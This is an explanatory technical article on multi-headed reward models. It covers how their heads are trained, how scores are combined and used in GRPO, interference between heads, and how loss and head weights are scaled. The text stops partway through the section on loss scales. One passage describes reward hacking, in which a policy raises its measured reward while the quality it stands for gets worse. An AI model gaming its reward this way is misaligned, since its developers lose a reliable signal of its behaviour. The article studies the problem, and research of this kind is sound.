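# Multi-headed reward models: interference between heads, weight tuning, and policies that game one head

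## What a multi-headed reward model is

A multi-headed reward model is a neural network that gives a text several scores at once, one for each quality its developers care about, such as helpfulness, correctness or safety. Developers use the scores to train the language models behind chatbots. This training needs a grade for every answer the language model tries out, and there are far too many for people to grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes one run with more than five million answers. Fixed rules could grade those because the questions came from mathematics, programming and logic, where a program can check the result. Developers can't write a rule that judges whether a letter of condolence is good. For tasks like that, they collect a limited number of judgements, from people or from another AI, and train a network to predict them.

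That network is the reward model, and the language model that trains on its scores is the policy. A reward channel is any single score a response receives, whether from a learned network or a fixed rule.

### From judgements to scores

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train one, a program feeds it examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The choice of loss for a reward model depends on what the annotators did.

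Suppose they compared two responses to the same prompt and picked the better one. Nobody has then put a number on either response, so the loss can only work on the gap between the two scores:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) )

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the chosen response, y₋ the rejected one, r the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) a function that converts the gap between two scores into a probability. This is the Bradley-Terry loss, named after a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the annotators' choice gets a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the loss unchanged, so a Bradley-Terry score means little on its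 own, which is a problem when adding it to a score of another kind.

If the annotators instead gave each response a mark s, say 4 out of 5, the usual loss is the squared error, (r(x, y) − s)². Marks carry more information than comparisons. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, give the example of two pairs of responses, one with marks 1 and 5 and the other with marks 2 and 3, which look the same once reduced to "the second is better". But good marks on several qualities are scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, argue that many reward models that rely on such marks score poorly because of this shortage.

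### From scores to a trained policy

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is a common way to train the policy on these scores. For each prompt the policy writes a group of G responses, and the reward model scores them all. The algorithm then asks how each response did compared with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

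Aᵢ is the advantage of response i, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the group's scores spread. Training makes the wording of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap on how much one update can change the policy and a penalty for straying from a reference copy of the model prevent abrupt changes. DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses per question for DeepSeek-R1, and the *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64.

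The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a side effect of the division. When nearly all the responses are right, or nearly all are wrong, the spread is small and the advantages are large. Suppose a rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 8 of 16 responses are right, each right response gets an advantage of 1. If only one is right, it gets 3.9. So GRPO discards the absolute size of the reward and keeps each response's standing within its group.

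### ArmoRM, piece by piece

ArmoRM, a reward model from Wang and colleagues, dates from 2024. That is old for this field, but few designs are as easy to study part by part.

They started with a version of Llama-3 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter language model, that had already been trained with the Bradley-Terry method as an ordinary single-score reward model. They removed its final layer. The remaining network, called the backbone, converts a prompt and a response into a long list of numbers, the features. Everything added later takes this same list as input.

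They put 19 heads on top of it. A head is a small output layer that produces one score. In ArmoRM, each head multiplies every feature by a separate coefficient and adds up the results. All 19 are attribute heads, meaning that each learns to score one named quality. Five of them cover helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, five more cover aspects of code, and one covers safety.

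The marks for the 19 heads came from eight datasets. One used a scale from 0 to 4, another used 1 to 10, and the safety data had only true-or-false labels, so Wang and colleagues rescaled everything to run from 0 to 1. The datasets ranged in size from 2,400 to 240,000 examples. No example had marks for every quality. A response from the safety dataset, for instance, has only a safety label, so training skipped the other 18 heads for it.

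The loss for a network with several heads is the sum of each head's squared error. A developer can multiply each term by a factor, called the loss weight, to make some heads count for more during training. ArmoRM used a loss weight of one for every head. It also kept the backbone frozen, so only the heads' own coefficients could change and no head could affect another. Fitting the heads then required only ordinary linear regression on a CPU.

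That gives 19 numbers per response, and a policy needs one. The plain solution is to multiply each score by a head weight and add up the products; the result is the combined reward. Wang and colleagues thought fixed head weights too rigid. Safety should count for a lot when the prompt invites a dangerous answer and for very little when it asks for help with algebra. So they trained a second, small network, the gating network, which reads the backbone's features for the prompt alone and puts out 19 head weights, none of them negative, that sum to one:

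R(x, y) = g₁(x)·r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x)·r₁₉(x, y)

Here gₖ(x) is the weight of head k for prompt x, and rₖ(x, y) is that head's score after a correction for length. The gating network learned the weights from ten datasets of comparisons, since annotators had not labeled the right weights for any prompt. It was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss on R, which favors any weights that score the chosen response above the rejected one.

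On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the single-score Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone and 89.3 for a reward model with 340 billion parameters. ArmoRM scored higher than the single-score model on reasoning (97.3 versus 86.4) but lower on easy chat (96.9 versus 99.4). The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the heads, because the gating network was trained on a large set of comparison data of its own. Ranking pairs of finished responses is also a much easier test than serving as the training target for a policy, which Wang and colleagues did not try.

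### Two responses, three heads

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the head weights. A user asks a chatbot how to get rid of a wasp nest in the loft. Response A explains in detail how to smoke the wasps out with a burning rag. Response B suggests calling a pest controller or waiting for winter, when the nest dies anyway. Three heads each score both responses from 0 to 1.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Combined, weights 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | Combined, weights 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.5 |
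|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.75** | 0.57 |
| Response B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.64 | **0.76** |

The responses and their scores from each head are the same in both cases, but A wins under the first set of weights and B under the second. If the weight on correctness stays at 0.3, the order flips once the weight on safety passes 0.31. GRPO makes the switch sharper. In a group of two, it always gives the higher-scoring response an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however narrow the gap, so a tiny change in the safety weight around 0.31 switches training from favouring the pest controller to favouring the burning rag.

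### Why build them, and what developers use now

The first advantage is that people can read the scores. Wang and colleagues imagine a reward model that gives a response a high score, 40% of it for helpfulness and 60% for length. Separate heads expose this fault, which nobody would notice in a single number. A developer can then correct it by changing a weight, without retraining the network. Developers can adjust priorities the same way, so a children's tutor and a tool for security researchers could use the same heads with different weights.

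Gating gives up some of this transparency. In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a model with ten heads for ten safety rules. They object that a gating network hides how much each rule matters, and they prefer one fixed list of weights that anybody can inspect. Their objection is valid but perhaps overstated. A developer can print ArmoRM's 19 weights for any given prompt, but nobody can easily explain why the network produced those weights or predict what it will produce for a new prompt.

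A multi-headed model also takes less computation than separate reward models. Nearly all the computation happens in the backbone, so a model with 19 heads needs one pass through the large network instead of the 19 that separate models would need. Zhang and colleagues first tried two separate models, which took two passes, and then put a Bradley-Terry head and a set of attribute heads on one backbone to reduce the computation.

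Research groups still build such models. In *IntelliAsk*, Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026) wanted a policy that asks good questions about scientific papers. They put three heads on a frozen backbone to assess whether a question shows effort, cites evidence and engages with the paper. The reward is the unweighted sum of the heads' yes-or-no outputs. Training the heads took half an hour, using expert marks from a study of 572 question-paper pairs. The heads agreed with the experts 72% of the time on average, against 53% for GPT-5 without special training. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models that read images as well as text. Their reward model had heads for helpfulness and harmlessness, plus a weighted score whose balance depended on the query.

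The large developers that publish their methods have taken other approaches. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-AI trained two separate reward models, one for helpfulness on 66,000 compared pairs and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Each general query got its score from only one of them, so the reward never traded helpfulness against safety within a single response. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a mixture of fixed rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that write out an evaluation of the response. The stated reason is that rules are precise but narrow, conventional reward models are steady but easier to exploit, and generative ones resist exploitation but give noisier scores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports dropping conventional reward models. Its specialist models still train with GRPO, but on tasks that no rule can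 check, the policy also judges the responses, using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.

Heads may be becoming less common, but the method of combining their scores is still in use. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the standard form of a rubric reward as a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion.

### Several heads on one judgement

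Some reward models have an ensemble of heads that all learn to predict the same thing, such as which response people prefer overall. The heads may start from different random parameters or train on different slices of the data. When they disagree, the score is probably unreliable, and a developer can discount it. Disagreement between heads that score different attributes isn't a sign of unreliability, because a rude, accurate answer should score high on correctness and low on courtesy.

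Two heads in the same model can score the same quality. ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads, one fitted to ratings from about 200 human annotators in the United States and one to ratings from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because the annotators and GPT-4 had followed different instructions.

### Where trouble enters

When a developer trains the backbone along with the heads, every head's error changes the same features, so training one head can make another less accurate or less confident. This is called head interference. Sharing a backbone can also help. Wen and colleagues found that their jointly trained model picked the better response overall in 96.3% of clearly different pairs, against 79.1% for a model with a single head, although GPT-4o labeled both the training and test data.

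Combining the scores is a separate difficulty. A person or a gating network has to set the head weights, and the wasp nest example shows what a small error in those weights can do.

The policy trains on the combined reward and has no other access to the qualities behind it. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward while the outcome it stands for gets worse. DeepSeek-AI used its learned reward models only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's final stage because it had found that longer exposure may lead to reward hacking. Having several reward channels creates more opportunities for it. Usually one channel, the primary reward, measures the main goal, and auxiliary rewards measure secondary goals such as brevity. For DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the main goal was correct answers, and an auxiliary rule rewarded keeping to one language. DeepSeek-AI deliberately accepted slightly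 worse performance in return for reasoning that people could read, but a policy can make the same kind of trade without anybody having chosen it, and the combined reward will still go up. This problem and badly chosen weights can occur with fixed rules as easily as with learned heads, but head interference can't, because rules don't share a backbone.

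## How training one head changes another

Training one head doesn't change another head's coefficients, so it can change the other head's scores only through the shared backbone. The evidence on this effect comes from learned heads and learned policies, not fixed rules.

### Gradient conflict

A head's update direction is the direction of change in the backbone's parameters that reduces that head's loss fastest (the negative gradient). At each training step, the usual procedure adds up the heads' update directions and moves the backbone a small step along the sum.

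In a backbone with only two parameters, head 1's update direction might be g₁ = (3, 0), which raises the first parameter and leaves the second alone. Head 2's might be g₂ = (−1, 1), which lowers the first and raises the second. The dot product of a step and a head's update direction is found by multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. A small step reduces the head's loss if this number is positive and increases the loss if it is negative.

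| Step taken | Direction | Gain for head 1 | Gain for head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1's direction alone | (3, 0) | +9 | −3 |
| Head 2's direction alone | (−1, 1) | −3 | +2 |
| Plain sum | (2, 1) | +6 | −1 |
| Sum after PCGrad | (1.5, 2.5) | +4.5 | +1 |

The plain sum makes head 2 worse because the two heads' update directions have opposite signs in the first parameter, and head 1's direction is longer. Researchers call it gradient conflict when the dot product of two update directions is negative, as it is here (−3).

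PCGrad, a method from 2020 whose name is short for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes from each direction the part that works against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / g₂·g₂) g₂ = (3, 0) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / g₁·g₁) g₁ = (−1, 1) + ⅓ × (3, 0) = (0, 1)

The two results sum to (1.5, 2.5), which helps both heads. With two heads, this always works unless their directions are exact opposites. With three or more, it can fail, because removing a conflict with one head can bring back a conflict with another.

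When the two heads' gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and PCGrad stops updating the backbone. Training tends to end up here if the heads have a real trade-off. At the lowest total loss the gradients add up to zero, so either neither head has anything left to gain or each could gain only at the other's expense. PCGrad can prevent needless damage before training reaches that point, but it can't find features that serve both heads if the backbone lacks the capacity to represent them.

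The benefit of PCGrad may be small in practice. In *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning*, Peché, Tsishurou and colleagues (2026) trained ten heads on one backbone to predict events in the game *World of Tanks*. The design is the same as in a multi-headed reward model, though these heads do not predict rewards. On the five yes-or-no predictions, PCGrad raised the average score from 0.8030 to 0.8044, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training took 4 hours 35 minutes instead of 1 hour 36 minutes, because PCGrad needs a separate gradient for every head. The paper reports no confidence intervals, so the gain could easily be noise.

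For a reward model it is possible to say more exactly where conflict comes from. Write f for the list of features, w₁ and w₂ for the coefficients of two heads, and e₁ and e₂ for their errors, meaning the predicted score minus the annotator's mark. With a squared-error loss, the change in f that helps head k fastest is −2eₖwₖ. The dot product of the two heads' directions is therefore

4 · e₁ · e₂ · (w₁·w₂)

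A response with working instructions for picking a lock, for example, is labelled high for helpfulness and low for safety. Early in training, both heads may rely on features that track how polished the writing is, so w₁·w₂ is positive. The helpfulness score comes out too low (e₁ is negative) and the safety score too high (e₂ is positive). The product of e₁, e₂ and w₁·w₂ is therefore negative, and the heads conflict over this response. If training shifts them onto different features, w₁·w₂ falls towards zero and the conflict fades. Training can't reduce the conflict this way in a model with a single head, because w₁ and w₂ are the same weights, so any two labels that call for opposite corrections conflict in full.

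Two heads can conflict even when they learn from different responses, because the same backbone parameters produce the features of every response. For example, one head may learn from jokes and the other from medical advice.

### What freezing the backbone prevents, and what it costs

The simplest cure is to leave the backbone alone. If the features are fixed, a head fitted by least squares has an exact solution:

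wₖ = ( Σ f fᵀ )⁻¹ · Σ f sₖ

Both sums run over the examples that have a mark sₖ for quality k. Zhang and colleagues derive the same formula as part of a proof. It depends only on the features and head k's own marks. ArmoRM, for example, has 19 heads on a frozen backbone, and adding a twentieth would not change the scores from the first 19. The loss weights don't affect the result either, because multiplying a head's loss by ten doesn't change where its minimum is.

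The drawback is that a head can use only the information already in the features. Suppose two answers about a painkiller differ only in the dose, 50 milligrams in one and 500 in the other. If the backbone turns both into nearly the same list of numbers, no correctness head can distinguish them, however many marks it trains on. Even if the features do capture the difference, it may be in a form that a head can't extract by multiplying and adding.

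Figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest how much this reduces accuracy. Their baselines include a classifier marked "Frozen", which they don't describe, but presumably only its output layer was trained. With 40,000 training comparisons, it picked the better response in 63.9% of test pairs, against 68.8% for an ordinary reward model with a trainable backbone. With 400,000 comparisons, the ordinary model reached 72.1% while the frozen one barely changed, at 63.8%, as one would expect if its features were what limited it.

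That backbone was Gemma 2B, a small Google chat model with no reward training. Wang and colleagues froze ArmoRM's backbone only after it had learned from a large set of comparisons, and its features were evidently much more useful. But freezing a backbone at that point also preserves any interference from the earlier training. An ordinary reward model often learns from a mixture of comparisons, some judged for helpfulness and others for safety, and a developer who later attaches heads to it inherits any interference the mixture caused.

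### Mixing helpful and harmless data

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) studied the effects of such a mixture in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They used HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. In its helpful part, annotators picked the more helpful response. In its harmless part, they picked the more harmful one, which counts as the rejected response in training. The researchers started from six language models, three sizes of SmolLM2 (135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters) and three of GPT-2. From each, they trained one reward model on the helpful part, one on the harmless part and one on both, and repeated every run with three random seeds. This produced 54 reward models, all trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and trainable backbones.

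The evaluation covered 17 helpfulness tasks and eight safety tasks, drawn from RewardBench and two similar benchmarks. On the safety tasks, models trained only on harmless data averaged 70.8%, while models trained on both helpful and harmless data averaged 60.6%. On the helpfulness tasks, models trained only on helpful data averaged 51.3%, and the mixed models averaged 50.3%. Mixing the data therefore lowered the safety average by about ten points but the helpfulness average by only about one.

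The averages don't show how crude the single-purpose models were. XSTest, one of the safety tests, includes both dangerous requests that a chatbot should refuse and harmless ones that only sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

| Training data | Should refuse: % correct | Should answer: % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless only | 98.7 | 5.8 |
| Helpful only | 11.5 | 91.4 |
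| Mixed | 86.1 | 63.9 |

The harmless models scored refusals higher almost regardless of the request, and the helpful models did the reverse. Only the mixed models could distinguish, to any useful degree, requests that should be refused from requests that should be answered. They are therefore the only ones of the three that a developer would want to use, even though a specialized model scored higher in each column by the usual scoring.

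Something similar may be happening in the helpfulness tests. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse response looks more impressive. The harmless models got 64% to 74% of these pairs right, depending on the subset, while the helpful models got 21% to 41%. Tanwar and Atanasova take this to mean that harmlessness training makes a model more robust to deceptive responses. But the harmless models also chose the wrong response in 82% of the easiest pairs from AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instruction following. A tendency to choose the less forthcoming response would explain both results without any gain in robustness.

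To measure how much of the specialists' ability survives mixing, Tanwar and Atanasova define retention. Let C be the set of test items that a model scores correctly:

retention = | C(mixed) ∩ ( C(helpful) ∪ C(harmless) ) | / | C(helpful) ∪ C(harmless) |

If the two specialists between them get 80 items right and the mixed model gets 50 of those right, retention is 0.625. Retention averaged 0.567 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on the safety tasks. It was high on tasks where a simple habit is enough, such as refusing offensive requests (0.87) and the harder AlpacaEval pairs (0.96), but around 0.25 on three of LLMBar's four adversarial subsets.

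The retention formula behind these averages counts lucky guesses. If two models guess at random on pairs, at least one will be right on about three quarters of them, and a third model that also guesses will "retain" half of those. If the mixed model's correct answers were unrelated to the specialists', retention would equal its accuracy. The mixed models' retention was not far above their accuracy, which was 50.5% on the helpfulness tasks and 61.0% on the safety tasks by the baseline that Tanwar and Atanasova give for their later experiments. On a test of precise instruction following, retention was 0.39, but all three kinds of model were right only 22% to 27% of the time, so none had an ability that mixing could have destroyed. The ten-point fall on the safety tasks is therefore better evidence of interference than the retention averages.

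Even where a mixed model still ranked a pair correctly, its scores were closer to zero than a specialist's. If the score were the whole reward, GRPO would correct for this by dividing by the spread within the group. In a combined reward, GRPO divides only after the heads are summed, so a head whose scores bunch together affects the total less than its head weight suggests. A test that only counts correct rankings won't detect this.

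### Inside the mixed models

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the cause inside the networks. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to its output. They ranked each model's neurons by average activity on its training data and took the top tenth as important. To check that these neurons mattered, they set them to zero and tested the model again. A harmless model lost about 12 points on the safety tasks and gained slightly on the helpfulness tasks. A helpful model lost 7 points on the helpfulness tasks and gained about 5 on safety.

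The important neurons of the helpful and harmless models overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Important neurons cluster in the later layers, so some overlap would occur by chance. To account for this, Tanwar and Atanasova drew random sets of neurons with the same share from each layer, and these overlapped by 30%. The two kinds of training therefore use many of the same neurons, though the models behave almost like opposites.

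Next they switched off three groups of neurons in the mixed models, one group at a time. Switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on the safety tasks and 4.4 on the helpfulness tasks. Accuracy fell by 1.2 and 0.8 points without the neurons important only to the harmless models, and by 0.0 and 0.8 points without those important only to the helpful models. The shared group is about twice as big as either of the others, because two equally large sets with a 50% overlap have two thirds of their members in common, but this difference in size doesn't account for the gap between drops of 10.0 and 1.2 points.

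This shows that the shared neurons matter, but not that the objectives conflict in them. The neurons could encode information useful for both objectives, such as whether the response is on topic. To test for conflict, Tanwar and Atanasova used activation patching. They ran a test item through a specialist, copied the values of its shared neurons into the mixed model, and recorded whether accuracy went up or down. Then they did the same with the other specialist. They scored the task +1 if both copies moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions.

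On the safety tasks, the average was −0.50 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for randomly chosen ones. The same neurons apparently hold values that work in opposite directions, depending on which data the specialist learned from. On the helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, both close to zero. The measurement is also rough. For the neurons that belong to only one specialist, the random comparison on the safety tasks was 0.00 instead of +0.375, so the baseline varies by nearly as much as some of the effects. I think the patching result is decent evidence of conflict over safety and no evidence of it elsewhere.

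The study has limits that matter for multi-headed models. The networks are small, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. All 54 models have a single head that produces one score, and the study mixed data, not heads. In the formula for conflict, w₁ and w₂ were therefore always the same, which is when opposite corrections clash most. A model with separate helpfulness and safety heads might have less conflict.

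### A case where joint training helped

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect with SMORM, their model that combines a Bradley-Terry head with attribute heads. They train the backbone along with the heads, and the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss plus the attribute heads' squared error. They also offer two theorems on why the heads should help each other.

The first says that for any response

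(average attribute score) ≥ c · (Bradley-Terry score) − ε

where c and ε are constants. The proof replaces both losses with least squares and splits the attribute heads' coefficients into a part that lies along the Bradley-Terry head's coefficients and a remainder. The first part gives c. The remainder gives ε, which stays finite because the features do. If the inequality holds with a large c and a small ε, a response can't get a high overall score while its attribute scores are terrible. But c depends on how strongly the attribute marks go together with overall preference. If they are unrelated, c is zero and the inequality promises nothing.

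Under the second theorem, joint training gives both kinds of head a lower expected error than training either alone. The proof uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely a set of data determines a network's parameters. An extra head can only add information about the backbone, so the parameter estimates vary less from one training set to another. Zhang and colleagues assume at this point that the heads are positively correlated, but the term they add is a square, which is positive even if the correlation is negative. Taken at face value, the proof would therefore imply that even heads that contradict each other gain from joint training.

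The theorem depends mainly on another assumption, that the model has enough capacity and training for its bias, or systematic error, to be roughly zero. The other parts of a head's expected error are label noise and variance from limited data, and the proof shows that the variance shrinks. Interference would appear in the bias, as the error left over when one set of features has to be a compromise between two heads. So the theorem is best read as applying to backbones large enough to fit every head well at once, where adding a head has the same effect as adding data.

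With Mistral 7B as the backbone, joint training on 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 human-rated responses raised the Bradley-Terry head's RewardBench score to 77.8, from 68.5 when trained alone, and the attribute heads' score to 79.9, from 66.0. These gains overstate the benefit of joint training because the joint model was trained on both datasets and each baseline on only one.

A smaller experiment with a three-billion-parameter Llama model removes that advantage. Zhang and colleagues summed each response's attribute ratings, used the totals to create comparisons, and so trained both kinds of head on a single set of annotations. The attribute heads still gained 5.5 points on one dataset and 6.3 on the other. The result is not conclusive, because the attribute heads started at 51.3 and 50.0, about the level of guessing, and improved unevenly. On the second dataset, the score for difficult chat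 fell from 46.1 to 40.1 while safety rose from 41.6 to 54.2. The comparisons were also derived from the ratings, so the labels agreed by construction, and interference is least likely in that case.

Joint training also changed the attribute heads' scores. RM-Bench pairs a correct response with one that contains an error but is written in the same style. Attribute heads trained alone gave the two responses the same correctness score on average, and gave them complexity scores that differed erratically when they should have matched. After joint training with 40,000 comparisons, the correct response scored 0.43 higher on correctness, in normalised units, and the variance of the complexity gap fell from 1.29 to 0.11. The backbone had apparently learned features from the comparisons that it couldn't learn from the small number of attribute marks.

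The benefit carried over to policies trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from a policy trained on SMORM's Bradley-Terry head with answers from one trained on an ordinary reward model. GPT-4o favoured the SMORM policy in 75.7% of cases with the smaller dataset and 71.3% with the larger. The reward did not use the attribute heads, so they could have helped only through the shared backbone.

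Even SMORM shows some interference at extreme loss weights. When the weight on the attribute heads was 10, the Bradley-Terry head did slightly worse than it would have alone, and when the weight was 0.01, the attribute heads did slightly worse than they would have alone.

### Contradictory labels and separate outputs

Suppose annotators find response A more helpful than B but B more honest than A. A single head trained on both comparisons has the loss −log σ(z) − log σ(−z), where z is the gap between the two scores. This loss is lowest at z = 0, where the head scores both responses equally. Two heads can satisfy both labels without any change to the features, because the helpfulness head can use coefficients that score A higher while the honesty head uses coefficients that score B higher.

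*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on policies. Each head is a complete output layer that assigns probabilities to the next word instead of scoring responses, and all the heads share one backbone. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy without a reward model, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Each comparison trains the backbone and the head for its own objective, but no other head. To generate text, a developer can use one head or average several.

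In one experiment they used comparisons in which the preferences for helpfulness and honesty disagreed. Separate reward models graded the results.

| Policy (Llama 3.1 8B) | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One output layer, pooled comparisons | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| One output layer, objectives kept apart and weighted | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Separate heads, averaged | 0.612 | 0.353 |

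The policy trained on pooled comparisons ended up far below its starting point. Labels that cancel out should only leave a policy indifferent between the responses, so pooling must have done some other damage as well. Separate heads avoided this drop, but so did MODPO, the method in the third row, which has only one output layer and combines the objectives with explicit weights. The pooled policy apparently did so badly because training treated comparisons about honesty and comparisons about helpfulness as the same kind of label, and separate heads are one way to keep them apart.

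On the full dataset, where most comparisons don't conflict, the pooled policy did reasonably well (0.604 for helpfulness and 0.306 for honesty) and the averaged heads did better (0.639 and 0.369). The individual heads hardly differed. The helpfulness head scored 0.347 on honesty, almost as high as the honesty head's 0.352. They all started as near copies of one output layer, and most of what they learned seems to have gone into the backbone they share.

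The averaged heads didn't always do better on every objective. In a tutoring task, they scored 0.689 for accuracy, below the pooled policy's 0.704, and only slightly higher for engagement. Shen and colleagues show that separate outputs can keep contradictory labels from harming a shared backbone. This makes it plausible that the same holds for reward heads, but they didn't test those, and a policy head, which chooses among tens of thousands of words, is much larger than a reward head, which outputs a single score.

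### Why the results differ

Agreement between labels explains part of the difference. Every head improved when Zhang and colleagues combined labels that mostly agree, but the pooled policy of Shen and colleagues collapsed when trained on opposing labels.

HH-RLHF is an awkward case in between. Its two parts don't strictly contradict each other, since a chatbot can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still explain how to bake a cake. A reward model can satisfy both if it distinguishes the requests. If it relies on a shortcut, such as scoring refusals high or low across the board, the two parts pull the shortcut in opposite directions. Telling the requests apart takes capacity, and here the sizes of the models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained are informative. These are the SmolLM2 models' accuracies on held-out comparisons of the kind each had trained on:

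| Parameters | Helpful only | Harmless only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 70.3 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
| 360 million | 72.8 | 72.3 | 68.5 |
| 1.7 billion | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.2 |

The loss from mixing shrinks from about 6 points to about 1 as models grow. On the eight safety tasks, the smallest mixed model averaged 18.6 points below its harmless counterpart, and the largest averaged 0.4 below. This fits the reading of SMORM's second theorem in which interference is the error that remains when a backbone is too small to fit every head well. If the trend continued, an eight-billion-parameter backbone like ArmoRM's would lose very little on similar data.

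GPT-2 does not follow this pattern. Mixing lowered the score of its smallest version by about 5 points and its largest by about 6, and the middle one did best. The largest mixed GPT-2 also varied more between runs than any other model, so unstable training may be the cause, or parameter count may be a poor measure of what a network can represent. SmolLM2 is also a much newer family with better pretraining, and three sizes of one family are weak evidence for a rule about capacity.

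A reward model with a single score can't rank A above B and B above A for the same prompt, however large its backbone. Separate heads can represent both rankings, although they may still compete for features if the backbone is small. A developer whose labels contradict each other therefore needs separate outputs, or at least a method that keeps the objectives apart.

### Joint heads against separate models

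The most direct test would use one set of marks to compare attribute heads on a shared backbone with a separate reward model for each attribute. Shen and colleagues ran a similar test with process reward models, which score a response step by step while the policy is still writing. They trained one model on a mixture of data for seven objectives, from mathematical accuracy to honesty, and compared it with models specialized for each objective. Using the joint model to choose among candidate next steps improved all seven objectives over the unaided policy. The joint model didn't beat the best specialist on any objective, though it often came close.

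Peché and colleagues ran the cleanest test of this, though on tank battles. They trained one network with ten heads on a shared backbone and compared it with ten single-head networks, each the same size, trained on the same 2.18 million battles. Every battle had a label for every head, so the joint model had no extra examples. It did better on eight of the ten predictions with a tenth of the separate networks' combined parameters. For predicting whether a tank would take damage, the joint model scored 0.795 and the separate network scored 0.747.

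The two predictions that got worse were the tank's future position, whose typical error grew by 7%, and which team would win, whose score fell from 0.835 to 0.821. Peché and colleagues describe predicting the winner as especially hard and long-term. The average score over all the yes-or-no predictions still rose from 0.777 to 0.803, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed that the prediction of the winner got worse.

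## Why loss weights and head weights are hard to tune

The loss weights and head weights of a multi-headed reward model act at different times. Loss weights shape the backbone while the reward model trains, which affects how accurate each score is. Head weights determine how much each score counts when a policy trains on the combined reward. Doubling the loss weight on safety at best makes the safety score more accurate, but does not increase the policy's reward for being safe. Doubling the head weight makes the safety score count for more, whether or not it is accurate.

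The evidence on loss weights and head weights comes from learned networks, not fixed rules. But the most thorough tests of loss weights used image-analysis networks, and those results may not carry over to reward models.

### Units as hidden weights

Loss weights matter only when the backbone trains along with the heads. Suppose annotators rate helpfulness and safety from 1 to 5, and a developer converts the safety ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. The range grows from 4 points to 100, a factor of 25. An error of half a point becomes 12.5 points, and the squared error grows from 0.25 to 156.25, a factor of 625. The annotators' judgements haven't changed, but safety now has the influence that a loss weight of 625 would have given it on the original scale.

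The full effect on the backbone builds up gradually. A head changes the features in proportion to its error multiplied by its coefficients. At the start of training, only the error is 25 times too large, because the coefficients start out small regardless of the units. As the head learns to produce scores up to 100, its coefficients also become 25 times too large, which makes the product 625 times too large. To undo the conversion, a developer would need a loss weight of 1/625 during training but would divide the head weight by only 25, because the combined reward uses the score, not its square.

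ArmoRM's developers rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 1, which keeps an attribute from dominating the loss just because its original scale was wider. Losses can still differ in size because some attributes' marks bunch together within that range. A head that always predicts the average mark has a mean squared error equal to the variance of the marks. That is 0.25 for a yes-or-no safety label that splits evenly, and 0.01 for correctness marks that typically lie 0.1 from their average. Dividing each attribute's marks by their standard deviation would make these errors equal, but if the correctness marks hardly vary because the annotators saw no real differences, the division mostly magnifies noise.

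### Two kinds of loss on one backbone

Squared error depends on the marking scale, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the gap between two scores has a magnitude of 0.5 when the head scores both responses equally, and it never exceeds 1, however wrong the head is. The gradient of squared error is twice the error, so it has no upper limit. With marks from 0 to 1, the two gradients are of similar size, since an error of 0.25 also gives a gradient of 0.5. With marks from 0 to 100, the equivalent error of 25 gives a gradient of 50, so the squared error dominates training.

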